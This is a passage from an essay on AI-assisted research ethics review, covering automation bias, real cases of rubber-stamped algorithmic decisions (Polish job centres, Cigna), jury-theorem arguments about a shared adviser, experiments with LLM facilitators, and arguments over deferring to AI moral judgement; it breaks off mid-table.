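The committee in the model checks less for good reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, summarises decades of research that found it in experts as well as novices, and describes its two forms:

- *Commission errors:* a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Suppose the preliminary report on the nurses' focus groups states that participants will be anonymous to one another. The protocol says that cameras will be on, but the reviewer accepts the report's version.
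- *Omission errors:* a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The report does not mention that nurses from the same hospital might recognise each other, and the reviewer doesn't think of it either.

An office can look for commission errors in its records by comparing recommendations with decisions, but it cannot look for omission errors this way because they leave no recommendation to compare.

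In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

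*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with a language model. The researchers randomly assigned 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, to receive either sound advice from ChatGPT or advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. The doctors given sound advice scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 73%. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the one in this experiment, but people may not be any better at catching those that remain, and may even have less reason to look for them if mistakes become rare.

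Neither experiment varied how much time the doctors had, so neither shows how much worse reliance becomes under time pressure. An IRB could find out by giving its members the same archived protocols and flawed reports, but allowing some members five minutes per file and others twenty.

Advice can also change a decision without anyone noticing. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and others to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. Similarly, a preliminary report that discusses data security at length might draw a board's attention away from how researchers will approach participants. In the AAAI-26 survey, only 14% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, but this figure may be too low because people are not always aware of what has influenced them. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting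 in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a person can remain responsible for a decision while the system redistributes "attention, confidence, and responsibility".

Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that members will defer to a model whose reasoning looks logical and authoritative, and will gradually lose the habit of independent judgement. They propose training members to question its output and adding reminders that it can be wrong. These measures are easy to adopt and probably worth having, but they are unlikely to be enough, because Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output.

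### Which faults get through

Whether a tool protects participants depends on which faults it finds and how much checking people still do. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 protocols have one serious fault each. Careful readers working without the tool catch 60% of these faults and miss 20. With the tool, readers act on every fault it flags but catch only 10% of those it misses.

| | Faults flagged by the tool | Other faults caught by readers | Faults that get through |
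|---|---|---|---|
| Careful readers alone | – | 30 | 20 |
| Tool flags 90% of this kind of fault | 45 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Tool flags 10% of this kind of fault | 5 | 4.5 | 40.5 |

The 90% row might apply to a missing paragraph in a consent form, and the 10% row to problems that depend on local context, such as the likelihood that nurses in a small town will know each other.

With these readers, the tool has to flag about 56% of faults to do as well as people alone. The AAAI-26 system's uneven results on planted faults suggest that one system can score above such a threshold in some cases and below it in others.

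The damage in the last row comes entirely from the readers' reduced checking. If they still caught 60% of the faults that the tool missed, only 18 would get through, slightly fewer than with no tool. Even a weak tool does no harm in this example if people read as carefully as before, but then it doesn't save them the time that the office usually bought it to save.

A good average can hide the problem. Suppose 40 of the 50 faults are of the kind that the tool finds easily and ten are local. With the tool, 3.6 of the easy faults and 8.1 of the local ones get through, or 11.7 in all, compared with 20 when readers work alone. An office that counted only the total would see a clear improvement. But readers alone would have missed four of the local faults, so the tool has roughly doubled the number that get through. Participants in the studies with local faults are worse off, and they may well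 be the people whose circumstances are least familiar to the software's designers.

### Polish job centres

Poland provides one of the best records of how often officials overrule software. From 2014 to 2019, its job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The program scored 24 pieces of information, including age, disability and answers to an interview. People in profile II had access to the most help, while those in profile III got little in practice. Clerks could reject the program's choice, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they did so in just under one case in 100.

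*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) gives a separate figure for corrections of below 4%, as reported in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025). The system made it easier for clerks to accept the program's choice, because they had to justify a decision only if they departed from it. AlgorithmWatch also found that most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

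Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the profiling tool the clerks deferred to did not meet basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to assumptions they had made in advance. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. People can therefore go along with a system they don't trust. This is a different problem from automation bias, and training in scepticism would not solve it.

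The override figures may also understate the clerks' influence. Some clerks chose the interview answers that would produce the profile they wanted, so they had nothing to override. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes clerks who adjusted the profile to the unemployed person's expectations, others who used it as one part of a wider assessment, and many who let the computer decide. An IRB specialist could do something similar by rewording a summary until the software proposed the expected review track.

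Much of the effective authority lay with the labour ministry. It calibrated the formula so that 60% of people would fall into profile II and 20% into each of the other two, and it later changed the target to 70% and 15%. The public did not know about either target. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, the ministry estimated in its documents that the change would affect the classification of more than 10% of unemployed people. One adjustment at the ministry could therefore affect a larger share of people than all the clerks' recorded corrections, even though the clerks formally had the final say. No statistical analysis showed that either split matched people's needs, as the law required.

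The government abolished the system after criticism from auditors, campaigners and the human rights commissioner, and a ruling by the Constitutional Court. The case applies more closely to IRB office staff than to board members, who usually do not answer to a supervisor for each decision. But members also have little time, and the ministry's power over the formula is the same kind of power as the power to set a triage threshold.

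### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Review times are another way to see whether a person is really deciding. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) obtained internal records from the US health insurer Cigna for their ProPublica investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. A Cigna system called PxDx checked each patient's diagnosis against a list of the tests and procedures the company considered appropriate for it. Mismatched claims went to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

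That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000 claims. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx used simple sorting technology and no AI, sped up payment for routine procedures, and did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Those points do not change the review times, and a patient whose claim is denied after treatment may still have to pay for it.

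The doctors had the formal authority to deny or pay each claim, but whoever wrote the list effectively made the decisions. The process gave the doctors nothing to read. Calling this automation bias would be misleading, because there is no sign that they looked at the evidence and then trusted the machine too much. Cigna also had a financial interest in denying claims. An IRB has no comparable interest in approving a bad study, although commercial boards depend on the sponsors who pay them.

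The figures rule out individual review, since nobody can read a medical record in about a second. A longer time would prove much less, because a reviewer may leave a protocol open for 40 minutes while answering email. The figures also don't show how many of the denials were wrong. A list of approved procedures can be accurate, and a doctor who read every file might have denied most of the same claims.

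### What an override rate leaves out

Poland's low override rate looks damning because researchers examined the program separately and found it faulty. The rate alone would not have shown a problem, since a careful reviewer will hardly ever overrule a tool that is nearly always right.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff override | 35 | 12 |
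| Right recommendations that staff override | 5 | 28 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 316 |

Offices A and B override the tool's recommendations at the same rate. Office A corrects 70% of the tool's mistakes and introduces only a few of its own. Office B overrides 4% of the wrong recommendations and 4% of the right ones, so its overrides are no better than random.

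A regulator who insisted on more overrides could make Office A worse. Green reports that some official guidance moves in this direction by warning that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. Green objects that a tool which needs frequent correction should be improved or abandoned. This is a fair objection, but a very low override rate is still worth investigating because either kind of office could produce it.

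Telling the two apart requires a separate judgement of the right answer. An office could fill in the table above for its own work by collecting blind decisions on a random sample of files, as suggested earlier for Chat-IRB. The sample has to include files in which the tool flagged nothing, or the office will miss omission errors. Time logs and records of which documents each reviewer opened would help explain the results.

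Many IRB decisions have no single right answer, so an office may not be able to fill in the table for them. It can still measure effective authority by changing the recommendation and seeing whether the decision changes. Suppose reviewers receive archived borderline protocols, and the software's report recommends full-board review in half of the copies and expedited review in the other half. If 90% of reviewers choose the full board when the report recommends it and 85% do when it recommends expedited review, the recommendation has little influence. If the figures are 90% and 20%, the software largely controls the choice, regardless of how many overrides are logged. Because the protocols are archived, no participant's protection depends on the result.

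### Does a human in the loop make a bad system acceptable?

Green mainly argues against the idea that a risky system becomes acceptable once a person makes the final decision. Green surveyed 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents, that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can often satisfy these restrictions by adding a person who approves everything. The other policies call for human discretion or for "meaningful" oversight, which in these policies generally means that people can override the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information.

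These policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, and Green argues that most of the evidence suggests they can't. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more people in jail. Explanations may not help much, since several experiments found that they increased people's trust in recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong. This finding casts some doubt on the Chat-IRB design, which relies partly on a model's written reasoning to let reviewers catch its mistakes.

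Green adds that requiring oversight can do harm if the oversight does not work. The requirement reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a system that would otherwise face closer scrutiny. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the front-line staff who failed to correct it. In an IRB, the blame could fall on the member who signs an expedited approval after reading a faulty summary.

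Green illustrates the problem with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may only support a conclusion the judge would have reached anyway. If the score is supposed to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and then its accuracy and fairness are a concern again. The same reasoning applies to an IRB office that calls its software "only advisory". Advice that never changes a decision can still save time, but an office that says its software improves decisions has to accept that the software has some control over them.

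One of several good replies to Green comes from evidence that Green cites as an exception. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse overrode many of a risk tool's errors, so people can catch mistakes under some conditions. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) studies those conditions in *How Context Matters*, using evidence from the Polish job centres. Earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking, but she finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also affect how well front-line staff oversee a system. An institution can change some of these. If clerks accept wrong profiles because they fear their supervisors, managers could start by not punishing them for reasonable disagreements.

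A second reply is that Green's standard may be too high. People working without a tool also miss faults, 40% of them in the example above, so a board that catches only some of a tool's errors could still do better overall than a board without the tool. This is a strong argument for using software, but it doesn't justify telling participants that a human check protects them from the software's errors.

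*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent experiment, in which a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out whole social science research projects, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In 100 runs, the model worked through every stage without human approval. In another 100, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and people had to make decisions at three points: the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. Three experts assessed the results and found at least one critical failure in 72% of the unsupervised runs but only 16% of the others.

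The largest improvement was with the least familiar data, a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. In the fault-catching example, by contrast, human checking failed where the tool was weak. The difference may be that the people at these gates made choices before they could see the later results, so they were not approving a finished product. But the experiment changed several things at once, though a smaller set of 80 runs suggested that the fixed code and the human decisions each helped. The researchers did not measure how much time or attention the decisions took. Even with both the fixed code and the human decisions, 35% of the supervised runs failed the test for a credible causal method.

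Zhu and colleagues show that people and fixed code can greatly improve on a model working alone. An IRB already has human reviewers, so it needs to know instead whether adding a model makes them better or worse. Green would require the institution to show, before adopting a tool, that the proposed oversight works and that the tool improves human decisions. The validation step in the Chat-IRB plan does not test whether members notice when the output is wrong, but an office could test this by putting a few deliberate errors into the reports before the system goes live.

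## Joint judgement and the effect of a shared adviser

People often rely on a committee to catch what one distracted or overloaded reviewer misses. Voting can cancel out individual mistakes, and discussion lets members share what they know. Members with different backgrounds notice different things, so a nurse on the board might see a risk in the focus groups that ten academics would overlook. All of these benefits may shrink if every member reads the same software report before the meeting.

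### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about majority votes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Suppose also that the members are independent, so that learning that one is right does not change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

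Take a board of five whose members are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three members are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. The board is therefore right about 84% of the time, although no member is right more than 70% of the time.

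If all five members have the same adviser, which is right 80% of the time, and always follow it, each member improves from 70% to 80%. But the board falls from 84% to 80%, because it now has one opinion counted five times. For the board to break even, the adviser would have to be right about 84% of the time. The break-even point is 78% for a board of three and 90% for a board of nine, so a larger board needs a more accurate adviser to avoid becoming less accurate itself.

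The board's mistakes also become harder to notice. Five members who follow the same adviser are all wrong in one case in five, compared with about one in 400 for five independent members. A chair who treats a split vote as a reason to look again would get no warning of these mistakes, because the vote would be unanimous.

In the table, each member separately copies the adviser in some share of cases and otherwise relies on their own judgement.

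| Share of cases in which a member copies the adviser | Each member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 84% |
| 20% | 72% | 85% |
| 50% | 75% | 83% |
| All | 80% | 80% |

A little deference helps the board slightly, but a lot harms it, even though every member keeps improving. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) shows that voters can defer to a leader and still be independent of each other. In its example, two voters raise their accuracy from 55% to 60% by agreeing more often with a leader who is right 80% of the time, yet knowing whether one voter is right still doesn't help predict whether the other is. The example is rather contrived, since the two voters are either both right or both wrong whenever the leader is wrong. But it refutes the common assumption that any shared influence makes the theorem useless. Estlund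 also shows that total deference to a fallible leader does break independence.

The board can do better still by voting first and consulting the adviser only when the vote is three to two. At least four members are right in 52.8% of cases, and the vote is three to two, in either direction, in 44.1%. If the adviser settles those close votes, the board is right in 0.528 + 0.8 × 0.441, or about 88% of cases. The same adviser lowered the board's accuracy to 80% when members read its advice first. The gain depends on the adviser's mistakes being unrelated to the members' mistakes.

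### Members who were never independent

One objection is that real members were never independent, so a shared adviser has less independence to reduce. Even people who vote in secret and never speak to each other share influences, such as evidence and professional training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these common causes usually make people right or wrong together.

IRB members, for instance, all read the same protocol. Suppose that one protocol in five describes its risks in misleadingly reassuring terms. Each member is right about 30% of those protocols and 80% of the others, which still averages 70%. A board of five is then right 79% of the time instead of 84%, and adding members could not raise that above 80%. Following an adviser that is right 80% of the time would make this board very slightly more accurate.

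Many boards already have a shared adviser, a primary reviewer who reads the file closely and presents it to the rest. If the others follow a primary reviewer who is right 70% of the time, the board is also right 70% of the time, and software at 80% would be a clear improvement. The software's break-even accuracy therefore lies between 70% and 84%, depending on how independently members judged before. Few boards could say where they fall in that range, but they could find out by collecting private votes before meetings for a few months. Unlike the software, the primary reviewer changes from study to study, so the blind spots change too.

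The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer before anyone votes. A committee checking whether a consent form omits a required statement has such a question, but there may be no correct answer to whether a risk is reasonable in relation to the expected benefit. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers at all. For those questions, a committee's value lies more in the reasons its members exchange.

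Different standpoints also matter more in discussion than in voting. A nurse who is the only member to see a danger loses the vote by ten to one if nobody talks, but can change the other ten minds with a sentence about how gossip travels on a ward. If the preliminary report has already set the agenda, she may never get to say it. (The presence of lay members may also matter for a board's legitimacy, whatever it does for accuracy.)

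### What panel discussion adds

Most of the evidence on discussion comes from grant panels. Individual grant reviewers agree little with one another. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports reliabilities for a single reviewer of 0.19 in the sciences, 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences, and about 0.23 in medical research. Two other studies found much better agreement, and one of them put the figure at 0.80.

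If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.33 for the average of two reviewers and 0.43 for three. The third review that NSF no longer requires was therefore worth having, at least if NSF's reviewers resemble those in the studies that found lower reliability. But that benefit comes from averaging the reviews, which does not require a meeting.

Meetings seem to improve reliability less than people assume. According to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a large European grant scheme, earlier studies found that panel discussion reduced disagreement among reviewers but did not make the final score more reliable. Suppose that three reviewers score an application 4, 6 and 8, and a persuasive colleague convinces everyone to give it an 8. A second panel might start with similar scores and settle on 5. Both panels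 end in agreement, but the applicant's result depends on which panel reviewed the application.

In the Marie Curie scheme, groups of about three experts discussed each proposal. Their scores before the meeting were close to one another and to the consensus score that followed, so discussion had little disagreement to remove. The study suggests that the generally high quality of the proposals may partly explain this.

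The format of the meeting is no better understood. *What makes an effective grants peer reviewer?* finds little conclusive evidence for the common view that face-to-face panels are the gold standard, though it cites one study in which reviewers took part more, and more usefully, in person. It also cites a finding that larger panels are more reliable, as the theorem would predict. Reviewers surveyed in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) thought discussion clarified differences of opinion and informed panel members who had not been assigned the application, but some complained that those members contributed little. If unassigned members vote after hearing only the assigned reviewers' opinions, they are close to being followers of a shared adviser.

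These findings suggest that NIH may lose less reliability than critics fear by not discussing its middle third of applications. They don't show whether NIH will fund the right applications, because discussion may correct a factual mistake without changing average reliability much. They also apply poorly to IRBs, because a grant panel's discussion mainly produces a score, whereas an IRB's can change the study, for example by replacing group interviews with individual ones.

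### Information that only one member has

Discussion should help most when members know different things, but groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the group can find the right answer only by combining facts that members hold separately.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used such a task to test a language model as a discussion leader. Using text chat, 138 groups of three strangers each had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings. Everyone saw four of them, and each member privately saw two more. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own sheet pointed to a different candidate.

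A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, a facilitator built on GPT-5 posted messages to the whole group, and in the rest it messaged members privately. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It had no access to the ratings or the identity of the best candidate.

All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (33%). With either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 groups did so (57%). This measure is strict because a group with two correct votes and one wrong vote counted as a failure. Groups with a facilitator were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from winning over the last member of a correct majority. An IRB decides by majority and would not benefit from that part of the gain.

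Even with a facilitator, groups did not share most of their private information. Groups without a facilitator revealed an average of 1.7 of the six private ratings of the best candidate, and those with a shared facilitator revealed 2.3. Groups with private messages revealed 1.9, which was not a significant increase, yet they did equally well on the task. Córdova and colleagues therefore do not claim that better sharing caused the better decisions. They also note that earlier work on similar facilitators found more sharing but no reliable gain in accuracy, and that they did not compare the software with a trained human facilitator.

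Board members usually know one another, and their hardest questions may have no single right answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The design is still a useful alternative to the preliminary report in Chat-IRB. The facilitator had no answer of its own, so members had nothing to copy. An IRB could use software in this way to ask whether anyone knows the hospital, or to point out that the non-scientist hasn't spoken yet.

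### Groups that receive a recommendation

When the software does recommend an answer, a group may question it less than one person would. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) found this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* They asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the defendant's profile and a prediction from COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case. Of the workers, 93 worked alone and the rest formed 92 groups of up to three, who discussed each defendant in a chatroom until they agreed.

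Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but their accuracy was not significantly different. This makes sense because COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants in the pool, little better than a coin toss, so following it more often adds almost as many mistakes as correct answers. If COMPAS had been highly accurate, groups that followed it as readily would probably have been more accurate than individuals. Discussion did not make groups better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, which should worry a committee that uses such a program.

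The chat logs help to explain the extra deference. Members used the prediction as a starting point for their opinions and as a tie-breaker when they disagreed. In the board of five, breaking ties was the best use of the adviser, but only because members had voted before seeing its advice. Here members used the prediction to choose between opinions it had already influenced.

Groups did have some advantages. They were more confident when they overturned a wrong prediction, and their accuracy differed less between Black and white defendants. Groups whose members had different habits of judgement relied on the program less than groups of like-minded people, though this did not make them more accurate. The participants were strangers earning small bonuses, with no training in the task, so an experienced board might well behave differently.

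Software seems to affect a committee differently as a member than as an adviser, which can have a great deal of influence without a vote. *Competent but Rigid* (2023) describes an experiment in which two teachers and an AI with equal power ranked student essays for awards. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in that study treated the AI as a secondary member, despite its formal vote, because it could not take much part in the group's discussion.

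### Software that argues against the recommendation

Committees have long tried to avoid easy agreement by asking someone to play devil's advocate. The role is awkward because colleagues can tell when someone doesn't believe their own argument, and the devil's advocate may worry about becoming unpopular. Using software for the role would avoid the second problem, because software has no standing in the group to lose.

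Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 350 people in 120 groups, again using predictions of reoffending. They trained a new prediction program and deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of its training data. In the test, it was right about only 37.5% of those defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. Participants made their own predictions first, then saw the program's, discussed the case and voted. One set of groups had no devil's advocate. Each of the other four sets had a different version of one built on GPT-3.5. It argued against either the program's prediction or the group's initial majority, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

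Only the version that argued against the program throughout the discussion improved accuracy significantly. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly six or seven percentage points on a case that 60% of groups get right. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. The gain is encouraging for a board that wants to question its software, but the evidence for it is weak. The result only just met the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047), and with four versions to compare, one such result could easily be due to chance. The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of defendant the program had been trained on, not from those it usually got wrong.

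The groups with the most accurate decisions also gave themselves the lowest ratings for performance and teamwork. A board that surveyed its members about such a tool might therefore drop it even though it was working. But in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant said a similar devil's advocate made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought that if the decision was the same either way, it was better to save the energy and do without the AI.

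The results suggest that software used by an IRB should direct its objections at the preliminary report rather than at the members. After a private first vote, the software could present the strongest case against its own recommendation and respond as members discuss it. Current models would argue much better than GPT-3.5 did, but they could also be better at persuading a board to reject a correct recommendation, so a trial would have to include cases in which the report is right.

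### Many committees with the same model

The problem of one opinion counted many times can also arise across institutions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked applicant left on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, both firms can have good reason to adopt the algorithm, yet both make worse hires on average than if neither had adopted it.

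The second hire explains this. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own evaluator instead, it gets a separate ranking. When the two rankings put different people first, the evaluator's first choice is on average better than the algorithm's second.

The loss from sharing an algorithm can be tiny. Suppose three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0, and rankings contain random errors that follow a standard model (the Mallows model). If a firm's own evaluator puts the best applicant first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time, each firm gains by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does. But the two hires together are worth 12.36 on average when both firms use it and 12.41 when neither does, which is less than half a percent apart. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes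 that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

The model fits research funders fairly well, because they choose from overlapping pools of applicants. It does not fit IRBs, because one board's approval of a study does not make it unavailable to another board. The harm to individual applicants is more general. Suppose four funders each wrongly reject 20% of good proposals. If their mistakes are independent, all four reject about 1 in 625 good proposals. If they all follow the same adviser, all four reject 1 in 5. Each funder's own error rate is still 20%, so none of them would see anything unusual in its records.

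The applicant would also find the four rejections hard to interpret. They look like four experts agreeing that the project is weak, but they may all come from one model's bias against an unfamiliar method. Rewriting the proposal for a fifth funder that uses the same software would not help much, and an appeal to people who rely on that software would not provide an independent second opinion.

In ethics review, shared approvals may be more dangerous than shared rejections. If one model misses a way that studies using online focus groups can expose participants, every board that relies on it may approve those studies. When boards judge separately, at least one is likely to notice the problem and warn the others.

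Supporters of a shared model can reply that variation between IRBs is a well-known fault. A study that one board exempts may wait months for full review at another, and participants in similar studies get different protection. US law has already moved towards uniformity. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required most federally supported studies that run at several US institutions to use a single board. A mistake by that board can affect every site in the study, so defenders of separate judgement cannot treat the present system as a set of independent checks.

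This reply is right about standards, since boards have no good reason to disagree about what "minimal risk" means. But boards that share a standard can still judge separately whether a study meets it, so some will catch what others miss. A shared model makes both their standards and their mistakes more alike. Buying from different vendors would help only partly if models from different companies resemble one another, as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did when they rated abstracts. Before relying on a second model as an independent check, a board could give both models the same files with planted faults and count how many faults they both miss.

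## Legitimacy and deference to a machine

If tests confirmed that a model judged ethics files better than the board using it, the board might seem to have a duty to follow the model. Whether it does depends on what gives a board the right to decide.

### Legal, perceived and moral legitimacy

A claim that a body has the right to decide can mean any of the following:

- *Legal validity:* the law gives the body the power, and the body follows the required procedure.
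- *Perceived legitimacy:* the people affected believe that the body may decide.
- *Moral legitimacy:* the body really is entitled to decide, whatever the law or public opinion holds.

A review body can have official standing without being entitled to make the decision it makes. In 1969 the US agency now called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention convened a panel to review the Tuskegee study. The panel let the study continue, though nothing entitled it to leave the men untreated.

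Making a model more accurate does not make its decisions legally valid. The Common Rule gives the power to approve studies to a board of people, so even a model that was right 99% of the time could not approve one unless lawmakers changed the rule. Greater accuracy might raise perceived legitimacy if people knew about it and cared.

Its effect on moral legitimacy is harder to settle. In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that one party normally has authority over another if the second would act better, given the reasons that apply to it, by following the first's directions than by deciding alone. A reliable model would seem to pass this test for a board that reasons less well than the model does. But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, such as choosing whom to marry.

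David Estlund argues that knowing better than others does not by itself give anyone authority over them. A doctor may know exactly what you should eat and still have no right to order you to eat it. An IRB has power over researchers and decides what risks they may ask participants to take. A model's accuracy can give the board a strong reason to take its advice, but it does not give the model, or the company that built it, a right to decide what may happen to the nurses in the focus groups.

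### Seah's argument

Seah (2025), in *Should RECs Defer to GenAI in Rendering Ethical Judgements?*, makes the most direct case for deference by research ethics committees (RECs). The argument has four premises:

1. Committees ought to make appropriate ethical judgements.
2. Making them requires moral expertise.
3. Committees currently lack that expertise.
4. There are good reasons to believe that certain kinds of generative AI will have more of it, and will therefore make better ethical judgements than most committees.

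The slides for the talk conclude only that committees should use such a model to "assist" them. In the abstract, published as *Should Research Ethics Committees Defer to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Seah argues that committees "should consider deferring" to its outputs. This stronger conclusion also needs the premise that a committee should defer to better judgement when it can get it. Seah calls the argument work in progress and defends deference only as a stopgap. He accepts that the proper remedy is to appoint ethicists or philosophers.

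In principle, a committee that uses a model for assistance weighs the model's reasons, while one that defers adopts the conclusion because the model reached it. Seah's slides describe a planned system called AREXIS, which would answer members' questions during meetings, recall past decisions and offer ethical analysis, but leave the judgement to the committee. This sounds like assistance, but members who lack the expertise to assess the analysis can only accept it or ignore it. In an interview about the proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, Seah asks what happens if the user cannot critically evaluate the model's reasoning, and suggests that institutions work out now what expertise their boards need for this.

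### Is there moral expertise to defer to?

The claim that committees lack moral expertise has some support. Seah points out that the law does not explicitly require it, that many committees include scientists, lawyers and religious leaders but no ethicist, and that members' training is often one brief course. Kass, Hyder and colleagues (2007), in *The Structure and Function of Research Ethics Committees in Africa*, cite a US study that found "serious concerns" with the quality of 14% of IRB reviews. They cite another US study that found boards concentrated on consent documents and spent less time on risk, participant selection and whether consent was voluntary. Both findings are about 20 years old and could reflect a lack of time rather than a lack of expertise.

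Seah uses "moral expertise" to mean the knowledge and skill to identify the moral considerations in a study and weigh them when they conflict. He thinks intuition and experience are not enough for reviewing a country's first trial that deliberately infects volunteers, or a study of vaping where vaping is illegal. This is plausible, but people who study ethics professionally disagree about how to weigh moral considerations. In a large survey of philosophers in 2020, roughly a third favoured each of the three main families of moral theory, which put consequences, duties or character first. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which philosophers read a set of moral dilemmas affected their answers at least as much as other people's.

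People can have expertise and still disagree. Lawyers on opposite sides of a case both know more law than their clients. An ethicist can notice a consideration that everyone else missed, or recognise an argument that failed in an earlier case. This expertise is a good reason to consult an ethicist, or a model with similar skills, but a weaker reason to adopt either one's final weighing of risks and benefits, because equally skilled people would often weigh them differently.

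In support of the fourth premise, Seah points to models built to imitate particular thinkers, such as DigiDan, a version of GPT-3 trained further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Its developers put ten questions to Dennett and the model, then asked experts on his work to pick his answer out of five. The experts succeeded about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time by guessing. The imitation is impressive, but it does not show that either Dennett or the model was right. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Current models would probably do better. But these ratings measure only how good the advice seems to readers, who may rate a confident mistake highly.

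### Validating ethical accuracy without an agreed answer

Seah accepts that a committee should not rely on a model's displayed reasoning until someone has validated the tool to something like the standard for clinical AI. A developer can check a scan-reading program's results against later biopsies, but there is no comparable check for whether a risk was reasonable. The Chat-IRB plan would compare the model with a board's past decisions, which is a problem if the model is supposed to be better than the board.

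Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a reference panel of ethicists or board members gives the correct one 80% of the time. The table compares three models.

| Model | Actually right | Agrees with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the panel, mistakes included | 80% | 100% |
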